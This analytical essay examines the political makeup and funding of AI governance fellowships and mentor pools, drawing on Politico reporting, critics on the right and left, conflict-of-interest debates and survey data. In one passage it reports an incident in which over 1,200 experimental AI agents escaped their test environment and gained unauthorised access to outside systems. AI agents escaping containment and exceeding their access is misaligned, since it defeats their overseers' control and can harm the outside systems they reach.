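A fellow who works for a Republican senator gets Republican supervisors, whatever the politics of the people who ran the training, so placement fellowships automatically provide some conservative mentoring. Research fellowships usually have no outside host to do this. At IAPS, for example, the supervisor may supply the project as well as comment on the drafts, so "host control" there would mean control by the mentor. The nonpartisan model's main safeguard is therefore weakest in the programmes where mentors most influence what newcomers think about.

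A neutral selection rule can also produce a lopsided group. Chilson told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that engineers used to face high barriers to policy work and gave up a lot to do it. Those who were optimistic or neutral about technology's effects on society went into industry, he said, "while the pessimists went into policy". If 80 of 100 equally qualified applicants are pessimists, and a programme picks 15 without asking about their opinions, it will pick about 12 pessimists on average. The same applies when a programme picks mentors from people who already work in the field.

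Chilson was giving his impression and cited no data. Many populist conservatives are also pessimistic about technology, so pessimism doesn't show that someone is on the left. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and overly burdensome regulation. This evidence makes it unlikely that Horizon trains everyone into one set of opinions, but a few dissenting essays don't show how common each opinion is.

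### Demand from both parties

Defenders of the nonpartisan model can reply that offices of both parties keep asking for fellows, which they would be unlikely to do if fellows arrived with an agenda. Nearly all Horizon fellows find a host, and more than 90% of alumni have taken full-time jobs in policy and government, according to a Binghamton University notice. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, created a defence fellowship modelled on TechCongress. Moran wants his new AI fellow to have expertise in AI, policy research or national security, which is close to what these programmes offer.

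Demand for fellows is weaker evidence of trust than it appears. When Horizon pays the salary, a short-staffed office has good reason to accept help even if it has doubts about where the help comes from. A job offer after the fellowship is better evidence, because the employer has watched the person work and has to pay them from its own budget. Two Horizon fellows received offers to continue in government, one after a placement at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other after one at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of export controls. But employers who make such offers are judging the fellow, and they may know very little about the people who taught that fellow.

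## The view that the network is a channel of influence for its funders

Critics of the network think its funders matter more than its mentors. They argue that a few wealthy donors, above all Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pay for so much of Washington's training, staffing and research on AI that they can steer what the government worries about. Critics on the left and the right both make this charge, but they disagree about what the donors want.

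### Politico's 2023 investigation

The most detailed account is still Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in Politico in October 2023. Bordelon (2023) found that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

Some Horizon fellows worked in offices that were about to write AI law. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation: the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had just proposed requiring AI developers to have a government licence, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

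Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the outside advice these offices could get. It gave RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and it had given the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million in two grants since 2019. An aide who called a think tank for a second opinion on a fellow's memo could easily have reached another Open Philanthropy grantee.

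Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that the focus on cataclysmic risk was "speculative science fiction". He feared it would distract Congress from the harms of systems already in use. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, listed bias, misinformation, and threats to copyright and privacy among those harms. Venkatasubramanian also made an objection that comes close to a complaint about mentors, which was that students pick up "viewpoints that get locked in place for a long time" from the movement's work on campuses.

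The claim that long-term risk crowds out present harms depends on attention being scarce. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress would give AI "one shot" and then move on. A RAND spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss both kinds of risk at once. Bordelon's article reports both opinions but does not count hearings or bills, so it does not show whether any crowding out had happened.

Raji also worried that few companies could afford to comply with a licensing regime. She expected licences to entrench the largest ones, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had close ties to Open Philanthropy.

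### Replies from within effective altruism

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Bordelon that the funder had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organisation. He said Open Philanthropy supported many groups that did not share its concern about catastrophe. He disagreed with Raji about licensing, arguing that rules for the most powerful models would burden the companies rich enough to build them, not smaller developers.

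Remco Zwetsloot likewise said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risk. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", wording that was no longer on Horizon's site when Politico looked. The same document said that applicants need not hold any particular worldview. The funder evidently wanted people who cared about its subjects, which is still a filter, though a looser one than requiring agreement with its conclusions.

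Effective altruists who discussed the article were less united than their spokesmen. Several found it unfair, for instance because it quoted Venkatasubramanian asking how likely these disasters were and how anyone could know, but didn't mention how much the movement had written on those questions. But one person who trusted Horizon thought it reasonable to raise the investments, board seats and marriage that connected Open Philanthropy to AI companies. Another passed on a complaint from Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, that the movement's institutions avoided funding public campaigns for a pause because they might lose influence inside those companies. If Elmore is right, the funders' closeness to industry has made the network more timid than its stated beliefs would suggest.

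### The conservative version

Conservatives took up many of the same facts two years later. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner traced Horizon's $2.9 million in seed funding and a later $11.8 million from Good Ventures to Moskovitz and Tuna. It reported that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy technology donors, had given millions more. It also reported that Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and that CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, who went on to run RAND, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

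David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a much larger claim that month. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors. Her research is about the source of the money, and Sacks's further claim that the money created the distrust needs evidence about why people distrust AI.

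More articles followed in the autumn of 2026, while Pentagon officials were attacking effective altruism by name. The Fox News article *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) described what critics call a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism" and reported that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI. Two days later, the Washington Examiner investigation *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) linked organisations that warn about AI to backers friendly to Anthropic.

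Some critics target the fellowships themselves. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* says programmes funded by Coefficient Giving have "embedded EA-aligned personnel" in Senate offices and federal departments, and it calls for scrutiny of these programmes. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* makes a similar complaint about the Tarbell Center, which places journalism fellows at outlets such as Bloomberg and The Guardian and gets a significant part of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

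Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) extends the charge to technical evaluators. It describes METR, a group that tests AI models, and its collaborator RAND as part of an emerging "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". But it also notes that RAND gets more than half its funding from the federal government. That makes it hard to treat RAND as the instrument of any one private donor.

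*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It begins with an incident that OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed on 21 July 2026, in which more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow down automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

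Wang connects both nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode, to effective altruism. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview, a philanthropic adviser that had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, donated to a political action committee funded largely by Anthropic through another group. Wang's evidence for Encode is its published list of donors.

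These ties are good evidence that the organisers knew the movement well and could raise money from it, but weak evidence that they planned their response in advance. People with shared beliefs and a shared funder would probably react similarly to a frightening incident without coordinating. The letter's publication also cannot explain the Kill Switch Act. By Wang's own account, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July, five days before the letter appeared, and cited the incident as his reason. The incident has also weakened the left's case from 2023, because a mass escape by AI agents, though far short of human extinction, makes loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction.

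### The attack from the left in 2026

Left-wing critics used to complain about neglected harms and now write more about wealth and industry. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the New Republic, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) thinks effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and wants "humanists" to lead instead.

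Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises the executive branch, argues in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026) that advocates and funders who believe AI could kill everyone should accept remedies they would otherwise dislike, just as people who need chemotherapy accept losing their hair and firefighters knock down part of a building to contain a fire. He treats this willingness as a test of sincerity. The test is a fair challenge to a donor who fears AI and also invests in it. It is weaker against people who reject a drastic remedy because they think it would fail.

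Critics on the right accuse the donors of trying to stop AI, while those on the left accuse them of protecting the companies that build it. The two camps nearly agree about Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that super PACs (campaign groups that can raise unlimited money) accuse the safety community of promoting regulation that would favour the company. Raji made much the same argument about licensing.

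Those super PACs also have wealthy backers, including Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* collects news reports that one of them, Leading the Future, has taken money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. An advocacy group connected to Leading the Future launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. Forlini describes the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. None of this makes the critics' facts wrong, but anyone who discounts Horizon's claims because of Moskovitz's money should discount the critics' claims for the same reason.

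### What the reporting establishes

The full charge is that the organisations share a funder, their people share that funder's beliefs, fellowships place those people in government, and policy changes as a result. The reporting contains strong evidence of the shared funding and the placements, mixed evidence of shared beliefs, and weak evidence of an effect on policy.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both acknowledge the early grants, but it is unclear how much Horizon depends on Open Philanthropy today. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy, and in 2025 Horizon told the Washington Examiner only that it had many donors from across the ideological spectrum.

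Reporters have also shown where fellows work. Venkatasubramanian called this "planting various people in various places", which implies that someone chose the places. Horizon says it does not direct fellows to particular offices, and a host has to agree to take the fellow. Whoever arranges it, a placement gives a fellow access, which can be very valuable in the right office.

The evidence about beliefs is mixed. The 2022 document and the staff's past jobs suggest that the programme began among people who worried about catastrophe, but some of the fellows it placed have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

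Young's office told Bordelon that its fellow had little to do with AI policy. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip manufacturing and research. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether a fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Offices like to present ideas as their own, so these answers are weak evidence of how much the fellows influenced policy. To show that a fellow changed a bill, a reporter would need drafts, emails or a colleague willing to describe what happened.

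The evidence of influence is better for the think tanks. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and asked the recipients of his email to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the proposal was not yet final. That October, according to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". Think tank leaders have an incentive to claim credit, and RAND says its rules stop funders from influencing its findings. Even so, Matheny was claiming an effect on policy from inside the network, and no one has produced comparable evidence for a Horizon fellow.

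Funders can also have influence by deciding which questions get people and money. Coefficient Giving does this openly, for example when it proposes projects for GovAI's fellows. For a newcomer with a three-month project, a funder's choice of subject probably matters more than any hidden plan to change a law.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, Senator Jim Banks's bill on chip exports, shows how hard it is to establish that a fellow's placement influenced policy. A company that wanted to sell advanced chips to China or certain other countries would first have had to offer them to American customers and clear any backlog of American orders. The Washington Examiner pointed out that many effective altruists favour export controls, but it did not show that the Horizon fellow in Banks's office had shaped the bill.

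Senator Jim Banks hardly needed persuading to support the GAIN AI Act. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* calls him a leading China hawk and explains the bill as a response to Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. In *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025), his office promoted the bill as a way to beat China. Senators Roger Wicker, a Republican, and Jack Reed, a Democrat, also backed it, which Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) attributes to growing concern in Congress about China's access to chips. Even if a fellow had drafted every technical threshold in the bill, its purpose would have been the same.

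The bill also met opponents with more power. Sacks, a presidential adviser, urged Republican senators to drop it, and Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration feared it would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American chips. The chipmaker Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. Banks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that Nvidia was spending millions of dollars on lobbying. The bill passed the Senate, but CCE Online News credits Nvidia and the White House with its defeat. If the donors were using the network to promote the bill, their influence was not enough to overcome this opposition.

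### The conflict of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight told Bordelon that fellows should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on issues where their backers could conceivably gain. His objection would apply even if every Horizon fellow thought AI harmless. Judges follow similar reasoning when they step aside from a case about a company whose shares they own, and nobody has to prove that they would have ruled unfairly.

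Bordelon documented several such interests. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Levine replied that the OpenAI money was a grant and bought no shares, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated anyone involved. Moskovitz promised to put any return on the Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

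The sums are now far larger. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and the New York Times reported that Moskovitz's stake was likely to be worth billions (article shared by Matrice Jacobine, 2026, in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). Moskovitz, a former nonvoting observer on the company's board, told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety. He has also said publicly that he fears AI is advancing too fast for society to control.

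His promise to give the money away removes most of the personal motive, but an institutional one remains. When Anthropic's shares rise, its philanthropic investors have more to give. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the field's next wave of funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and the Bull Moose Project expects tens of billions of dollars from them. Groups that advise the government on how to regulate Anthropic could therefore come to depend on Anthropic's success.

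It is unclear which rules would help the company. Raji thought licences would protect it from competitors, Levine thought they would burden it, and its co-founder Jack Clark opposed them in 2023 because they looked like "picking winners". But Stretton's test depends only on whether a backer could gain, so even the GAIN AI Act might fail it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, told Congress that the bill would help American AI labs, among others, get scarce chips, and Moskovitz owned part of one such lab.

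A test this broad would apply to many fellowships. Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for fellows in Congress, and their donors have interests too. If every such fellow had to avoid the subjects they know best, short-staffed offices would rely more on lobbyists. Zwetsloot said he would rather see government employ its own experts, so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it. Stretton also exaggerated in saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". A nonprofit paid these salaries, although Blumenthal's fellow had come from OpenAI.

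David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a milder request for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared the arrangement to a hypothetical one in which the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paid for foreign policy experts in Congress through a seemingly separate foundation. Research fellowships could easily require the same disclosure from mentors. A newcomer whose supervisor suggests a project on licensing AI companies ought to know who pays the supervisor and whether that donor owns shares in a company that would need a licence, which the supervisor's party affiliation would not reveal.

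## How lopsided the pool of mentors is, and why

Nobody appears to have surveyed AI governance mentors about their politics. Fellowships publish their mentors' employers and research interests, but not the mentors' party or ideology. Any estimate therefore has to start from surveys of related groups, mainly effective altruists and technical AI researchers, and from the careers mentors list in their biographies.

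### Surveys of neighbouring groups

The largest of these is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran most recently in 2024, with 2,078 respondents. In the same year, AE Studio surveyed about 125 technical alignment researchers and, in a separate questionnaire, about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the survey of alignment researchers. For comparison, Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) reports the views of American adults from more than 13,000 interviews.

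| Group | Left, liberal or progressive | Right or conservative |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2025 | 28% | 35% |
| Effective altruists worldwide, EA Survey 2024 | 70% | 4.5% |
| Effective altruists in the US, EA Survey 2022 | 77% | 2.1% |
| Effective altruists, AE Studio 2024 | about 80% | about 1% |
| Alignment researchers, AE Studio 2024 | about 55% | about 3% |

The questions differed, so small gaps between the rows mean little, but the gap between American adults and American effective altruists is large. Conservatives outnumber liberals among American adults, while the effective altruists had about 37 people on the left for each one on the right.

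The right-of-centre share depends a good deal on whether libertarians are included. In the 2024 EA Survey, 4.5% of respondents were on the right and 7.3% were libertarian, which gives about 12% combined. Another 11.9% placed themselves in the centre. A libertarian mentor might get on well with the Cato Institute or the tech right, but would not necessarily know anyone in a populist senator's office.

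Nobody knows how well the EA Survey represents the movement, because there is no list of its members. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged people are less likely to respond. The number of respondents fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024. Over the same period, some respondents shifted from the left to the centre-left, and one reader suggested that leftists had quit after the movement's scandals.

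Rethink Priorities checked this by following people who had answered both surveys. Of the 228 who had called themselves left in 2022, 27% had moved to the centre-left by 2024. Leftists were about as likely as centrists to be missing from the second survey. Roughly 75% of everyone from the left to the centre was missing, compared with 85% of the centre-right and 83% of the right. That might mean conservatives leave the movement faster, but those last two groups had only 61 and 18 people, and some may have just skipped the survey.

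AE Studio claims, based on its surveys, that more than 98% of effective altruists and alignment researchers are not conservative. Only six of about 375 respondents called themselves conservative, four of them alignment researchers. Even in a random sample of 125, four conservatives would be consistent with a true share of about 1% to 8%. "Not conservative" also includes many people who are not on the left. About 45% of the alignment researchers did not call themselves progressive, and many wrote in their own labels, which AE Studio grouped under "Other".

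The sample was not random, however. AE Studio recruited almost everyone by posting on LessWrong and the effective altruism movement's forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. A LessWrong reader who had abandoned the survey suspected that busy, senior people had done the same, leaving mostly junior respondents. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Berg and colleagues add that 18% led or helped to lead an organisation. These figures are a good answer to the worry about seniority, but they don't rule out the possibility that researchers who read LessWrong differ politically from those who don't.

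Surveys of political identity don't cover opinions about AI policy, and AI researchers can be less keen on regulation than the public. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. When asked about AI systems that can feel and perceive, 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers. So a programme that recruits its mentors from AI research won't necessarily get people who want more regulation than the average voter does.

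### From the surveys to the mentors

None of these groups is the same as AI governance mentors. Even among highly engaged effective altruists, only 12.8% chose government and policy as their main career strategy. The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed study how to make models behave, while many governance mentors are lawyers, economists or former officials who may have no connection to effective altruism. The estimate could be off in either direction, because mentors from law schools probably make the pool more liberal than the surveys suggest, and those from the armed forces probably make it less liberal.

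About 27% of Americans with postgraduate education call themselves conservative and 36% call themselves liberal. By a rough calculation, about 15% of American mentors would be conservative if half resembled that group and half resembled American effective altruists. The share would be about 7% if four-fifths resembled effective altruists, and about 2% if all of them did.

Without a direct survey, my best guess is that conservatives make up 2% to 15% of mentors in research fellowships, not counting libertarians. This range excludes the Republican staff who supervise people in placement fellowships such as Horizon. Small programmes can easily end up with no conservative mentors. If 7% of the pool is conservative, a programme that picks 15 mentors at random will have none about a third of the time.

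### Counting mentors by employer

Mentors' biographies show where they have worked, and therefore whom they are likely to know, but not how they vote. ERA has published unusually full lists of its mentors, with 12 for 2023 and 16 for 2024, including one person who appears in both years. Of these 27 people, 12 describe mainly technical research, so the count below covers the other 15. They are sorted by their main employer or university at the time, and then by every earlier job they mention.

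- **Main employer.** Eight were at universities, including four doctoral or graduate students in North America who worked on AI law, economics, governance or security policy. Seven were at think tanks or research nonprofits, three of them at Rethink Priorities.
- **Government and military experience.** Five had worked in or for a government or armed force. They include the retired vice admiral, a law professor who had served at the White House Council on Environmental Quality, and a former official in Singapore.
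- **Effective altruism.** Three mentioned the movement or Open Philanthropy by name.
- **Party politics.** One had worked on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Nobody listed a Republican campaign or office, or a think tank that calls itself conservative or libertarian.

This is a small, two-year-old count from one programme. Short biographies leave out jobs, and someone else might classify one or two of the mentors differently. The admiral may also know plenty of people in both parties from his time at the Pentagon. Still, a newcomer looking for an introduction to a Republican congressional office would have found no obvious person on either list to ask.

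The governance mentors at MATS come from similar institutions. MATS describes eight policy and governance streams for autumn 2026, mostly without naming the mentors, but it has pages for some of them. According to those pages, McKenna Fitzgerald and Mauricio Baker, a chip specialist, are at RAND, and Stephen Casper teaches public policy at Harvard and previously worked with the UK AI Security Institute. These are too few people to calculate meaningful percentages.

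GovAI has at least some right-of-centre connections. It lists the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation among the places where its staff, affiliates and alumni have worked, alongside the National Security Council and several centrist think tanks. The list doesn't separate people who supervise fellows from former fellows, and it gives no numbers. GovAI also commits its Washington fellowship to "intellectual diversity and bipartisanship" and wants fellows from a range of political backgrounds. A politically mixed group of fellows would learn from one another, but it wouldn't make their supervisors politically mixed.

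### Age, education and universities

The simplest explanation for the skew is that effective altruists are young and well educated, and such people tend to be liberal. The median age of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey was 31. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, about 34% call themselves liberal and 23% conservative, and people with postgraduate education also lean liberal.

These gaps are far too small to explain the figures for effective altruists. If youth and postgraduate education each independently shifted people to the left by as much as they do in the general population, together they would produce about 2.5 liberals for each conservative, but the EA Survey found about 37 people on the left for each one on the right in the United States. Causation could also run partly the other way, since a movement that appeals to liberals will attract more young people.

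Elite universities might account for some of the remaining skew. Respondents to the EA Survey named Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard most often, and about 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. But a large majority had not, so the politics of elite universities can't explain most of the skew.

Universities probably matter more for mentors than for the movement as a whole. More than half of the 15 people on ERA's lists worked or studied at one, and programmes that want supervisors with research experience will look there. If, for illustration, left-leaning academics outnumbered conservatives four to one among those available as mentors, a programme that recruited them without considering politics would still end up with a mostly left-leaning group. It would, however, have a far larger share of conservatives than effective altruism does.

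### Who wants to do this work

People's values also affect whether they choose the field. Berg and colleagues gave alignment researchers a standard questionnaire about moral values and found that they cared a great deal about compassion and little about tradition. Their scores on liberty were roughly normally distributed. Someone who puts family, faith and national loyalty first may be less attracted to a field whose founding arguments concern humanity as a whole. Geoffrey Miller tried to interest people with those priorities in the same subject in his speech to national conservatives.

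The leftward lean seems better explained by left-leaning people joining than by people moving left after they join. Among the 292 EA Survey respondents who were centre-left in 2022 and answered again in 2024, 11% had moved to the centre and only 2% to the left. However, the period was short, and the people who could be traced may be unusual.

A programme may be able to influence self-selection among mentors. A conservative lawyer might be willing to supervise a project on AI liability but have no interest in effective altruism. If the programme posts its invitation on the movement's forum, that lawyer will probably never see it, and the programme may conclude that conservatives are not interested.

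### Recruitment through friends

People in the field also recruit through personal contacts. Pivotal, a research fellowship in AI safety and governance, offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends a candidate it accepts, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026). Some people move between roles or programmes. MATS notes that McKenna Fitzgerald worked there before becoming a mentor, and Stephen Casper appears on ERA's 2024 list as well.

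Clay tried to measure this movement in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 current fellows and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and IAPS. More than 10% had gone on to another fellowship, and about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, though Clay calls the second figure preliminary. Keeping trained people is a success for the programmes, but it also means that many future mentors will be drawn from current fellows, so a skew among fellows can last for years.

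But friendship networks can't keep a pool lopsided by themselves. Suppose a pool of mentors is 2% conservative and replaces all its members every few years. Half the new mentors come through friends and have the same political mix as the old pool, and half come through an open call in which 20% are conservative. The pool would be 11% conservative after one round and more than 15% after two. For the skew to persist, conservatives must also apply less often, be rejected more often or leave sooner. A programme could check all three by asking applicants and departing fellows an anonymous question about their politics, and it would learn more from this than from another survey of the whole movement.

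### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's money

Some people in the field blame its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, for the imbalance. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, wrote that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He thought this was because Dustin Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with the right. In his view, any policy group that depended on Open Philanthropy would then avoid working with conservatives for fear of losing its funding, and billions of dollars would be pushing AI policy towards polarisation.

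Habryka had pieced this together from things he had heard, and said he might have some details wrong. He also had a grievance against Open Philanthropy, which had stopped funding most of Lightcone's work. But another commenter, who was more sympathetic to the funder's political caution, shared his concern. This commenter thought many of the "bipartisan" projects Open Philanthropy supported were quite left-wing in practice, and suggested asking what share of each project's staff was Republican.

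Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy responded after the 2024 election and confirmed part of the story. Good Ventures had said some time earlier that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser did not specify which kinds and said the boundaries were fuzzy, but he insisted that Good Ventures was far from refusing to fund anything slightly right of centre. It already funded work that engaged with Republicans, such as Horizon's fellowships, and Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to other donors.

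Muehlhauser's main point was that there was a shortage of good projects, not of money. His team had spent years looking for right-of-centre groups working on catastrophic AI risk and had found only a few that met its standard. Millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for more groups, and he invited anyone who wanted to start or expand one to apply.

Habryka doubted that other donors could make up for Good Ventures. He estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced, and he believed outside donors rejected most of the grants Open Philanthropy referred to them. Muehlhauser said the 95% figure was wrong, including for his own team, and Habryka acknowledged that the share might be much lower in AI policy, which he knew less about. Neither published a breakdown of grants that would settle the matter.

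They also disagreed about why there were so few projects. Habryka argued that Open Philanthropy had not met most of the people who could do good work on the right, partly because of its own earlier choices. Muehlhauser asked him to send those people to its open call for proposals, and said his team counted it in a project's favour if it was right-of-centre.

Both accounts could be largely true. A conservative who hears that the main funder avoids the right has little reason to spend six months planning an organisation, and the funder then sees few good proposals. Potential founders' beliefs about what the funder will support matter more here than its exact limits. In a discussion of Good Ventures' decision to stop funding several other subjects, Moskovitz accepted Habryka's impression that Moskovitz's decisions had had a chilling effect, but said he had not intended this. Another participant,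 Jason, thought a donor was entitled to decline work that conflicted with its values, but that one this large should be open about it so that others could fund the work instead.

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. He did not expect this to change much in practice, because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors by then. The announcement supports Habryka's claim that there had been a meaningful boundary, and Muehlhauser's claim that it could move.

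Outsiders can't easily tell how much right-of-centre work Good Ventures has funded since. The clearest public change is in who makes the recommendations. In July 2026 the funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, put Caleb Watney in charge of its US AI policy work (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank that Coefficient Giving had supported from early on. Coefficient Giving's *Caleb Watney* lists earlier jobs at two free-market organisations, the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center, and at the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute. With that background, he probably knows more people on the free-market right than most grant-makers in the field do, though not necessarily more populists.

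Conservative organisations can also get money for AI work elsewhere. Semafor reports that OpenAI is funding a joint project on AI and American workers by the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute. Such grants could produce future mentors who never relied on Good Ventures for funding, although their funder would have an even more direct interest in AI policy.

Money is unlikely to be the original cause of the skew. The politics of individual effective altruists did not depend on which advocacy groups Good Ventures would support, and most respondents to the EA Survey do not work in policy. Funding has more influence on which organisations exist, which matters because programmes usually recruit mentors from people who already work in the field. Coefficient Giving could show how large this effect was by publishing how many right-of-centre proposals it received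 and recommended before and after October 2025. A sharp rise in good proposals would suggest that Habryka was right about the deterrent, while a continued shortage would support Muehlhauser.

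## How a mentor's background shapes a newcomer's framings and contacts

A lopsided pool of mentors matters only if mentors pass something on, such as a way of framing problems, or contacts and a name that employers recognise.

### Questions, vocabulary and objections

Two MATS mentors approach American AI policy from different starting points. McKenna Fitzgerald, a specialist at RAND, has fellows prepare for future incidents. Samuel Hammond leads AI policy at the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation. MATS's *FAI AI Team* lists his suggested projects, which include work on model legislation for regulatory sandboxes (schemes that let companies test products under relaxed rules), the supply chains behind an industrial boom, and ways to develop and place conservative AI talent.

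Fitzgerald's fellows begin with what might go wrong, while several of Hammond's questions are about how America could build and use more AI. The two lists overlap, since Hammond also suggests work on cybersecurity and outside auditing. Both mentors also accept other ideas. A fellow with firm interests could probably write much the same paper for either mentor, but a fellow who arrives without a topic is more likely to take one from the mentor's list.

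The mentors' vocabulary differs too. On MATS's site, Fitzgerald's description of the stream refers to "policy windows" and a "warning shot", meaning an alarming incident that falls short of catastrophe. Hammond writes about "reindustrialization" and "positive diffusion", the spread of useful AI through the economy. Calling an incident a warning shot assumes that something worse may follow, while wanting to speed up diffusion assumes that wider use will mostly do good. Both assumptions are defensible, but a newcomer who has read only people who share one of them may not notice that it requires an argument.

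Mentors also decide which objections a draft must answer. Jon Askonas, a politics professor with good contacts among Washington Republicans, described some likely objections in Lee's *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*, an interview from December 2024. He predicted that a senior policymaker such as JD Vance would name China as the top AI threat, followed by censorship, economic effects, and perhaps a few others before "AI safety". He said existential risk was "not very compelling" in Washington as a reason to act.

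This was one person's impression, and AI has changed a great deal since, but it still suggests questions that a liberal supervisor might not think to ask. For example, if a draft proposes that a federal agency approve models before release, the supervisor might not ask whether a hostile administration could use that power to control the models' political output. A supervisor who hears this objection every week will raise it at the outline stage, while a newcomer without such a supervisor may first hear it from a Senate aide who has already lost interest in the proposal.

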